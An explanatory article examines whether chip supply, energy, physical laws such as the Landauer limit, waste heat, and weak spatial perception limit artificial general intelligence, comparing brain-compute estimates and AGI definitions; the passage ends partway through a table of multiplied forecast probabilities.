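# Physical, energy and perceptual limits on artificial general intelligence

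## The two arguments and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of tasks people can do, unlike systems that do one job, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive, and some expect it never will. Two of the arguments that it will arrive late or never are about the physical world. One is that the chips and electricity needed to train and run very large AI models will run short. The other is that current systems perceive space and act in it too poorly to count as general. Some critics make both arguments, but they rest on different evidence, and either can be wrong even if the other is right.

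### The energy argument

An AI model is a very large mathematical function with, in current systems, billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training sets those numbers by passing data through the model and correcting them little by little. Inference is the running of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist of arithmetic on an enormous scale, and the energy argument starts there:

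1. General intelligence needs far more computation than today's systems use.
2. Computation needs chips to carry it out and electrical power to run them.
3. The supply of chips and power cannot grow fast enough.
4. Therefore general intelligence will come late or never.

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers makes one version of the argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). Computation is a physical process, he argues, in which a chip has to carry data from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and the resources needed to carry it grow with the square of the distance. He also argues that equal steps of progress need exponentially growing resources. If each step takes ten times as much as the last, the third takes a hundred times as much as the first. For years, he says, better chips offset this growth, so spending rose only roughly in line with results. He thinks chips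 have now all but stopped improving, and in December 2025 he estimated that scaling, the building of ever larger models, had one or two years left.

Even if the claim about returns is true, capability keeps rising linearly as long as resources grow exponentially. The argument that progress will stop therefore depends on the third premise, that this growth in resources will end.

Testing that premise requires distinguishing power from energy. Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, in watts; energy is the total used, in joules or watt-hours. A chip that draws 700 watts for 24 hours uses 0.7 kilowatts × 24 hours = 16.8 kilowatt-hours, or about 60 million joules, since a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. Either can run short without the other. For example, a grid might supply enough energy over a year to run a data centre but be unable to meet its power demand at every moment.

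The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chip makers quote a peak speed in FLOP per second, and utilisation is the share of that peak a real workload achieves. It stays below 100%, largely because circuits spend time waiting for data. In an illustrative example with round numbers, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. At 700 watts each, they draw 7 megawatts and use about 4.9 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling. At 20% utilisation, the run would take twice as long and, if the chips drew the same power, use twice the energy.

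Algorithmic efficiency describes how much computation a given level of performance takes. Better methods reduce that amount, so the computation that general intelligence needs is not fixed either. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar of hardware, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for algorithms. Their product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. The algorithmic factor needs no extra electricity. The two hardware factors are based on dollars rather than watt-hours, so they reveal less about power supply than they might seem to.

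Genewein and colleagues stress that all of these rates are uncertain. Dettmers would dispute the outlook itself, because he considers the transformer, the design behind today's language models, already close to the physical optimum. That would leave little room for further gains from better algorithms.

### The perception argument

1. General intelligence includes perceiving space and acting in it.
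2. Current AI systems do this poorly.
3. More training of the same kind will not fix it.
4. Therefore current systems, and larger versions of them, will not be generally intelligent.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, defend the first premise. Embodiment means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. They point out that even abstract planning depends on physical detail. For example, a route to a goal is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor can bear the load. One could object that navigation and motor control belong to robotics, not AGI. Tan and Jaiswal answer that the same argument would also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning. Their answer shows that the boundary of AGI is a choice, but it does not settle where to draw it.

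The first premise also has two readings. It can mean that physical skill is part of what "general intelligence" means, or that a system needs a body to learn things required even for mental work. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, rejects the first reading but leaves the second open.

Dettmers supports the third premise with a reason that links the two arguments. He writes that robots improve with data much as language models do, but that data from the physical world cost too much to collect. His point concerns the robot policy, the trained model that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. It does not apply directly to a system that only processes pictures, because pictures are cheap to collect.

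Systems of that kind are usually vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. In a common design, software cuts the image into a grid of square patches. An image 336 pixels on a side, cut into patches 14 pixels on a side, gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Each patch holds 588 numbers, the red, green and blue values of its 196 pixels. A component called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for the patch's place in the grid, and updates each list using the others, so that the list for a patch of plain grey can come to represent part of an elephant's ear. Another component converts the resulting lists into the format that the language model uses for tokens, the fragments of words it works with. The model then processes pieces of image and pieces of text in the same way.

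An ordinary photograph doesn't record distances, so a model has to infer how far away things are, what their hidden sides look like and how the scene would appear from another position. Researchers use the term spatial reasoning for working out positions, distances, orientations and movements. A specialist model, built for one task, can do that task without using language. A depth estimator, for example, outputs a distance for every pixel.

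Whether a model does this "poorly" depends on what it is compared with. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a raw score means little until people have taken the same test. A score of 70% is strong if most people score 50%, but it shows a serious gap if nearly everyone scores 95%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for setting this human baseline. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The system's result is the percentage of those people it outperforms.

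Such a percentage measures performance on the test, and inferring an ability from it requires care. A system may answer a question about where a lamp stands by spatial reasoning, or only by guessing that lamps stand on tables. Burnell and colleagues also warn that test questions may have leaked into the training data, and that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task.

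### How strong a limit is

Both arguments are about limits, a word that covers claims of very different strength. The strongest is that physics forbids something. The Landauer limit, for example, is the minimum heat that any device must release when it erases one bit of information. To use such a law against AGI, someone would have to derive the least energy that general intelligence needs and show that no possible supply could meet it. One working counterexample would refute the claim, and the human brain is an obvious candidate. The brain is an equally obvious candidate for refuting the claim that physics rules out a machine that sees and acts in space.

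A weaker claim is that no known engineering can reach the goal, even though physics permits it. Measurements of the best existing chips can support this claim, along with a record of whether each known route to improvement still yields gains. For perception, the right evidence is a controlled experiment that tests whether the errors persist when the model is larger or has more data of the same kind. A new method could remove such a limit, so the limit cannot show that the goal will never be reached.

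A still weaker claim is that progress will be slower than its promoters hope. Forecasts, construction records, waiting times for grid connections and growth rates of robot data are all relevant to this claim. Delay is a real constraint, and may be the most important one for a company that has already bought the chips, but it only justifies predicting a later date for artificial general intelligence.

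Genewein and colleagues similarly distinguish fundamental physical and mathematical limits from diminishing returns and from the "frictions" that might slow development, and they treat the size of those frictions as an open research question. Dettmers does not keep these separate. He calls further scaling "physically infeasible" because costs now rise exponentially, but exponential costs exhaust budgets and supply chains without breaking any physical law. His points about moving data across a chip do concern physics, but they affect the resources computation requires and do not set a maximum on it. This evidence does not establish a limit strong enough to support his title's claim that AGI will not happen.

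### What counts as general intelligence

How much either argument has to prove depends on the definition of AGI. Dettmers complains that people who predict AGI within a few years leave physical tasks and resource costs out of their definitions. His own definition requires robots or other machines that do economically meaningful work in the physical world. The survey definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers only occupations that are primarily non-physical. Most published definitions also concentrate on mental work, but they differ in ways that matter here.

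| Source | Standard of comparison | Range of tasks | Physical ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dettmers | People in general | Everything humans can do | Required |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% of economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Not required |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Adds generality, but not required |
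| Genewein and colleagues | Median human | Most cognitive tasks | Not required |
| Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI* | Well-educated adult | All of ten cognitive domains | Motor skills and touch left out; vision included |

A system that could do every office job but could not unload a dishwasher would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and fail Dettmers's. Dettmers calls physical work the largest economic sector, but he also writes that factories are already automated and that the remaining robot tasks are not economically meaningful. If so, it is hard to see which physical work a future system would still have to master to meet his definition.

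The perception argument still applies when a definition of AGI excludes physical work. Architects and radiologists do largely non-physical jobs that depend on perceiving space correctly, and the Forecasting Research Institute's wording exempts no occupation. Hendrycks and colleagues give visual processing a tenth of their total score and count memory for navigation under another domain. They reserve the label AGI for a score of 100%, so a system that failed at vision would not qualify however well it did elsewhere. They gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, 57% overall and 4 of the 10 points for vision, a result that is now a year old. The same weakness might not matter under a definition that requires only "most" cognitive tasks.

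Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out the body so that they measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The theory of human abilities from which they derive their domains does not separate mind and body in this way. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that one standard list of the theory's broad abilities includes touch, smell, the sense of movement and the control of movement. Burnell and colleagues include the body in part, listing depth perception, spatial localisation and motor control among the abilities to test. They do not detail touch and smell because it remains unclear how important those senses are for intelligent behaviour.

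*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticises the exclusion of physical tasks from definitions of AGI as a value judgement that ranks the mental above the physical, and singles out the framework of Morris and colleagues for giving no reason for it. The paper adds that physical tasks are no harder to turn into a test. One old example is the coffee test of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. Morris and colleagues do observe that physical skills lag behind mental ones in current AI, but that lag does not justify leaving physical skills out of a definition.

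The energy argument depends on definitions too. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the arrival of AGI at 2050, if it arrives this century. The survey's criteria cap the system's running cost at five times that of equivalent human labour, so a machine that could do all the required work but used too much electricity to stay under the cap would not count as AGI. It would count under the definition of Genewein and colleagues, which sets no limit on cost.

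The same facts can yield opposite verdicts depending on how AGI is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess the claim under five families of definition. The standard for AGI was met under the family that counts task performance but not under three others, and the economic family could not be assessed without data on whether AI replaces labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the disagreement is visible in the definitions themselves.

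Forecasts also use different definitions of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert predictions, notes that the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus may be harder to meet than one based on remote office work, because robotics lags. Dates from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute are therefore predictions of different events. *Physical AI* (2026) calls the more demanding goal "physical AGI", meaning a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and learns new skills without being redesigned for each task.

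## What physics and the human brain say about the energy needed

The minimum energy that general intelligence needs depends on the minimum energy physics allows for each step of a computation and on how much computation general intelligence takes. Physicists have known the first number since the 1960s. Estimates of the second are mostly based on the human brain, and they differ by a factor of a hundred million or more.

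### The least energy for one operation

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out why erasing information must release heat. A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit puts the cell into a fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, a measure of how many arrangements a system could be in, falls by k × ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is 0.693. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which means that Q must be at least k × T × ln 2. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C:

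1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

One joule therefore pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Chip makers count arithmetic operations, not erasures, so comparing a chip with this limit requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note for the organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that the chips of early 2025 performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, or used 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. They assume that each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, erasing eight bits, and they add two more for intermediate steps. On these assumptions, the chips use 3.5 million times the minimum energy, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

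Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses about N bits in an ideal circuit and N × log N in a more realistic one. For 16-bit numbers, the more realistic figure is 64 bits if the logarithm is to base 2. An ordinary multiplier also discards information at many of its hundreds or thousands of logic gates, so a thousand bits per operation is not unreasonable for conventional designs.

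| Bits erased per operation | Minimum energy at 300 K (joules) | Energy of a chip at 10¹³ FLOP per joule, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 35 million |
| 10 | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.5 million |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 540,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 35,000 |

Every row uses the same physics but a different circuit, and the choice of circuit changes the room for improvement by a factor of a thousand. The chip figure is a round number. The 700-watt chip in the earlier worked example performs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, and using that value would widen every gap sevenfold.

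Takahashi puts the switching energy of a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, roughly 3,500 times the limit for one bit. An operation that takes 10⁻¹³ joules uses as much energy as 10,000 such switchings because it involves many transistors and moves data across the chip. Davidson and colleagues accept an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that current chip technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Closing the rest of the gap would require a different technology.

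### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Other gates lose no information, such as one that keeps the first of two bits and flips the second if the first is 1. It turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), and applying it again restores (1, 0).

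Reversible computing builds whole programs from gates of this kind. In the 1970s, the physicist Charles Bennett showed that such a machine could avoid filling up with intermediate results by computing the answer, copying it to a blank register, and then running the program backwards until its working memory is clean. In principle, the heat per operation can then be brought arbitrarily close to zero. The machine needs extra memory and extra steps to do this, and it must run slowly because fast switching wastes energy. Takahashi is uncertain when, or in what form, reversible machines will be available.

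Even a reversible machine needs energy to keep learning. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) considers a machine that uses the reversible gate described above to copy facts about its environment into a blank register. The machine can do this while releasing almost no heat, but it uses up blank memory, which takes energy to prepare. If its memory is finite, it must eventually overwrite something, and the Landauer limit then applies again. At 300 kelvin, the machine can acquire at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits of knowledge about its environment per joule of heat.

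That ceiling is very high. If an adult brain holds 10¹² bits of learned information, about 100 gigabytes, acquiring it would release at least three billionths of a joule of heat. This figure covers only storing the information, not working out what to store, but it shows how little energy the law requires. Takahashi and Hayashi describe the ceiling as a yardstick far beyond current hardware. They assume nothing about growth and set no minimum power for a general intelligence.

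Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to get from erased bits to intelligence itself. He measures intelligence, I, as a weighted score over a set of tasks, and assumes that it is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations a system performs: I ≤ αN. The constant α is the yield, the amount of useful intelligence per irreversible operation. From this he derives a lower bound on power, P, per unit of intelligence:

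P / I ≥ F × k × T × ln 2 / (α × τ)

F is the factor by which the hardware exceeds the theoretical minimum, and τ is the time the computation takes. In the formula, the two main ways to save power are less wasteful hardware (a smaller F) and a better algorithm (a larger α). The formula contains no assumption about growth either.

The weak point is the assumed proportionality between irreversible computation and intelligence. Perrier defends it by arguing that planning involves irreversible steps, because it merges several imagined futures into one decision and overwrites memory. But Bennett's method suggests that a machine could undo much of that work after copying out the decision. Perrier himself says that the proportionality is an assumption and that its generality is unclear. Nobody has measured α, so the bound yields no figure in watts. If α is large, a general intelligence could use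 almost no power and still satisfy the theorem.

### Signal speed, heat removal and the size of a machine

A designer who cannot reduce the energy each operation uses can build a bigger machine, but Takahashi points out that the distance between a machine's parts limits how fast it can respond as a unit. Signals travel no faster than light, about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A computer with parts on opposite sides of the Earth would need at least 0.13 seconds to send a signal along the surface and get an answer, slightly longer than the tenth of a second he gives for the brain's response time. It could split into local copies that act separately, but reconciling their information would also take time. This limits how far a machine could surpass everyone else, but it doesn't prevent a machine from matching a person, because the brain already responds as a unit using signals far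 slower than light.

A machine's heat has to leave through its surface. If the machine doubles in every dimension, it has eight times the volume to produce heat but only four times the surface to release it. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away. In orbit, heat can leave only by radiation, as *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) emphasises in discussing space-based data centres. An ideal black surface at 300 kelvin radiates 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need 2.2 square kilometres of radiating surface. That is a large structure to launch, but no law of physics forbids it.

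Davidson and colleagues combine the limits on chips and energy into one estimate of how far AI could go. They ask how much effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits, counting gains in both hardware and software:

- Chip technology could add about 6 orders of magnitude by approaching the Landauer limit, and more if reversible computing works.
- Chip production could add about 5. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity by their estimate, and that share might rise a hundredfold, while solar power on Earth might raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold.
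- Capturing all the Sun's output from space could add another 9.
- Software could add about 13. They put a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP and guessed that a then-hypothetical GPT-6 would need 10²⁹, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. They then added 4 to 12 more for improvements on the brain itself and took the midpoint.

The total is about 24 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, or 33 with the whole Sun. These figures don't include a growth rate, so they don't predict how fast anyone will close the gap, or whether anyone will. The software figure is the least certain because it depends on the assumption that one operation in GPT-6 is worth as much as one in a brain, and on a guess about how inefficient brains are.

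### Waste heat on a planetary scale

Waste heat also limits the 3,000-fold rise in energy capture, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that the world's energy use averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Human-added greenhouse gases trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Waste heat is negligible today, but it grows with energy use even if no power station emits carbon. Balbi and Lingam find that if total energy use kept growing by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years.

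How much energy use heats the planet depends on the source. Fossil fuel and nuclear power release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels use sunlight that was arriving anyway, so they heat the planet only by being darker than the ground or sea they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's simplest model, the extra heat is the power captured multiplied by (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ), where A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and Aₛ is the share the panels reflect.

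Davidson and colleagues' ceiling of three thousand times today's energy use is about 120 watts per square metre. If nuclear plants supplied it, the model gives a warming of about 31 °C. With solar panels that reflect 10% of sunlight, the extra heat is 27 watts per square metre and the warming about 8 °C. Even perfectly efficient panels would have to cover 40% of the planet. The last few factors of ten in the Earth-based estimate are therefore physically possible but hardly compatible with people living on Earth. Davidson and colleagues say that they set human constraints aside.

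Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) reach a much more alarming date in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, which calculates when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C. The time in years is about 10 divided by the annual growth rate, so it would take 1,000 years at 1% growth and 67 years at 15%, the paper's figure for the recent growth of AI's electricity demand.

The 67-year figure depends on the odd assumption that all of the world's energy use, including cars, steelworks and home heating, grows at the same rate as AI's. The calculation starts from the world total of 633 exajoules a year. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI at 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, which is about 1.6 exajoules. If only that part grows at 15%, it takes 40 years to reach 633 exajoules, and the total rises from 67 years to about 107. After 107 years, AI would be using nine million times as much energy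 as it does now. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow the growth earlier, including electricity prices and a shortage of training data.

Zhu and Zhu also assume that computation will keep growing exponentially, and argue that heat, more than data or capital, will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. They assume there is a limit to how much heat the planet can release before its ecology collapses, but they don't quantify it, so they can't estimate when we would reach it. They propose that AI will solve the problem by making society more efficient, saving more energy than it uses. In their example, each joule of computing eliminates ten joules of waste elsewhere, but they give no evidence that this ratio is realistic.

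All three waste-heat arguments concern endless growth in total energy use. They do not limit the energy available for a first general intelligence, or for a great many such systems.

### The brain as an existence proof

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 20 years, or 175,000 hours, it uses 3.5 megawatt-hours, and by then a person can speak, drive and hold down a job. The illustrative training run described earlier used 4.9 gigawatt-hours, 1,400 times as much. Some researchers object that evolution did part of the brain's training beforehand, and the 3.5 megawatt-hours also leave out the energy used by the body, parents and teachers. The power needed to run a trained brain is harder to dispute. We know that physics permits human-level intelligence at 20 watts because billions of people have it. This doesn't prove that silicon chips will reach human-level intelligence at an affordable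 power, which depends on how much computation the brain's abilities require.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to answer that question. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, giving most weight to one that follows the signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he estimates that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals pass through synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The computation needed to model when neurons fire and how they learn plausibly falls within the same range.

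A second method starts from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need far more computation, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The estimates differ this widely even though the retina is one of the best-understood pieces of neural tissue, which shows how uncertain the subject is. One of Carlsmith's other two methods uses the brain's energy budget and the Landauer limit, and the other uses the amount of communication between the brain's parts.

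He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, instead estimate 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, which is 100,000 to 1 million times his first figure. The table below shows the power each figure would require on a chip that achieves 10¹³ FLOP per joule, and the cost of that electricity at an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

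| Estimate | FLOP per second | Power | Electricity cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of range | 10¹³ | 1 watt | 0.01 cents |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 100 watts | 1 cent |
| Carlsmith, high end of range | 10¹⁷ | 10 kilowatts | $1 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 10²⁰ | 10 megawatts | $1,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | 10²¹ | 100 megawatts | $10,000 |

Real machines would need more power, because utilisation stays below 100% and cooling also uses power. Even so, the last row describes only a large data centre. If that row were right, running a single artificial mind would be extremely expensive but physically feasible.

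Part of the disagreement is about how much biological detail to model. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ signals a second would require 10²¹ FLOP per second only if each signal took a million FLOP to model. Carlsmith cites work that needed a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron, which could imply about that figure for the whole brain. Very precise signal timing or more complex computation in a neuron's branches would also raise the total. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so modelling every one may be unnecessary.

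The estimates also answer different questions. Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks, which he distinguishes from both the minimum needed and any "equivalent" of the brain in FLOP. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write of what the brain "performs". If that is meant literally, the upper end of their range is hard to reconcile with the Landauer limit. A 20-watt brain performing 10²¹ operations a second would have 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each, while erasing ten bits at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The figure can still make sense as the number of operations needed to imitate a brain on a digital computer, since an imitation can take far more steps than the original. But it would then depend on the method of imitation, and a better method would lower it.

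Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only an 80% chance that AGI will need computing power within four orders of magnitude of their estimate for the brain, a range of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second. This range overlaps with Carlsmith's.

### The Erasi equation

The boldest attempt to turn the brain into an argument against AI comes from two neuroscientists, Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. Their subject is artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine significantly more intelligent than humans. They estimate its power with what they call the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial Superintelligence":

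E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

- E(brain) is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts.
- The factor f is the number of times more efficient a brain is than computer hardware, which they put at 2.7 × 10¹³.
- G is the number of human brains the machine has to match. They use 8 billion, on the grounds that humanity's achievements are collective.
- The last term, s, is the margin of superiority. They use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

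The product is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's total output. If G is set to 1, so that the machine has to beat only one person, the product is still 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 800 times the United States' generating capacity.

The result depends almost entirely on f, which Stiefel and Coggan derive from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. A supercomputer drawing 270 kilowatts took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. They scale the power up to 2.7 gigawatts because a human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than real tissue. An arithmetic error in the paper makes f four times too large. The paper uses 9 × 10⁸ for 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts, but the correct figure is 2.25 × 10⁸.

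A factor of four hardly matters here, and the other inputs are no more certain. *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023), a preprint of the argument, gives the simulation's slowdown as a factor of 300,000, although taking eight hours to simulate one second is a factor of about 30,000. It sets G at 8 million, based on a guess that 1% of people spend a tenth of their lives planning and coordinating for the rest. Its estimate is 7.8 × 10²² watts, a hundredth of the figure in the published version.

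If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough for one brain, and a chip achieves 10¹³ FLOP per joule, then one artificial brain draws 100 watts and f is 100/12, or about 8.3. With the other published inputs unchanged, a superintelligence meant to outthink all of humanity three times over needs 12 × 8.3 × 8 billion × 3 = 2.4 × 10¹² watts, twice the generating capacity of the United States. Changing f alone lowers the answer by more than twelve orders of magnitude. If G is also set to 1, the superintelligence needs 300 watts.

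Stiefel and Coggan would reject the substitution. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. The analogy fails because a mental task doesn't fix the number of computing steps in the way that moving a given cart a given distance fixes the work, apart from losses. For example, someone can multiply 99 by 99 by adding 99 to itself 98 times, or by subtracting 199 from 10,000.

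The comparison also measures the wrong thing. The paper describes f as the efficiency of brains relative to processors "running AI algorithms", but the Blue Brain software was a detailed model of cells and tissue, which no AI company uses to answer questions or recognise images. In an example from Carlsmith, an image-recognition network needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at ten pictures a second, which is about the rate at which people can recognise images. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1–10% of the brain's neurons. If recognising pictures were all it did, scaling up to the whole brain would give only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per second. The visual cortex does much more than that, so this figure is not a reliable estimate for the brain, but the example shows that a machine can reproduce a useful part of what neurons achieve without simulating their chemistry.

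The energy needed also depends on the hardware. Blue Brain's computer delivered about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule on the simulation, roughly 2,000 times less than Davidson and colleagues' figure for AI chips, though part of the difference comes from AI chips using less precise arithmetic. Stiefel and Coggan concede that imitating the brain's function without its biological detail might reduce the power needed by a factor of a thousand. They consider that far too little, but it would bring their single-brain case down to 9.7 × 10¹¹ watts, just under the capacity of the American grid. Their conclusion is milder than the preprint's title. They consider superintelligence highly unlikely on current computer architectures, but explicitly do not claim that it is impossible in principle.

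### The case for low requirements

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, argues nearly the opposite. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card of the time, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He defines human-level as being able to do science like the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate covers running such a system, not training it, and assumes engineers have known how to build one for about three years.

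Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count and lowers it. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a better figure than 10¹⁵, prefers the lower firing rate, and allows one FLOP per signal. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, close to the card's 8.3 × 10¹³. He then argues that this is still an overestimate, because it includes the computation needed to imitate neurons. Similarly, a laptop takes orders of magnitude longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. Byrnes would divide the figure by perhaps another 100 for programming the brain's learning method directly, but says he has no justification for that number.

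In December 2025 he added a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly on a PC struggled to reach full speed at 3 gigahertz. Less faithful programs had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, so perfect reproduction needed a clock speed roughly a hundred times higher. The example counts directly against Stiefel and Coggan's premise, though the people who wrote the less faithful programs knew how the console worked. Nobody knows the brain that well, so we can only guess which of its details a machine could leave out.

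Byrnes also disputes the argument that the brain's 20 watts imply a vast amount of computing. That argument assumes evolution must have pushed neurons close to the Landauer limit, but a nerve fibre spends energy along its whole length just to carry a signal, which erases no information. Byrnes quotes Carlsmith's full report, which puts the heat released by a typical signal in the cortex at 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT, and doubts that each signal does millions of FLOP of unavoidable work.

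Memory is the weaker half of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could hold and read through 100 times a second. In June 2024 he raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes after considering people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew thousands of books almost word for word. That would not fit in the 16 gigabytes he had assumed, and the card could read through it only ten times a second. He still kept his headline odds. His biggest doubt is that researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and use brute force instead.

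If they do, his estimate will be far too low, perhaps for years. But he notes that in 2023 anyone could rent eight data-centre chips for less than $10 an hour, so even if a human-level system needed ten times his estimate, it would still be cheaper than many professionals.

### Ten probabilities multiplied

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also apply their high estimate of the brain to the question of cost. They wrote for a competition on the chance of "transformative" AGI by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They split that outcome into ten events, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

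| Event by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
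| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.40% |

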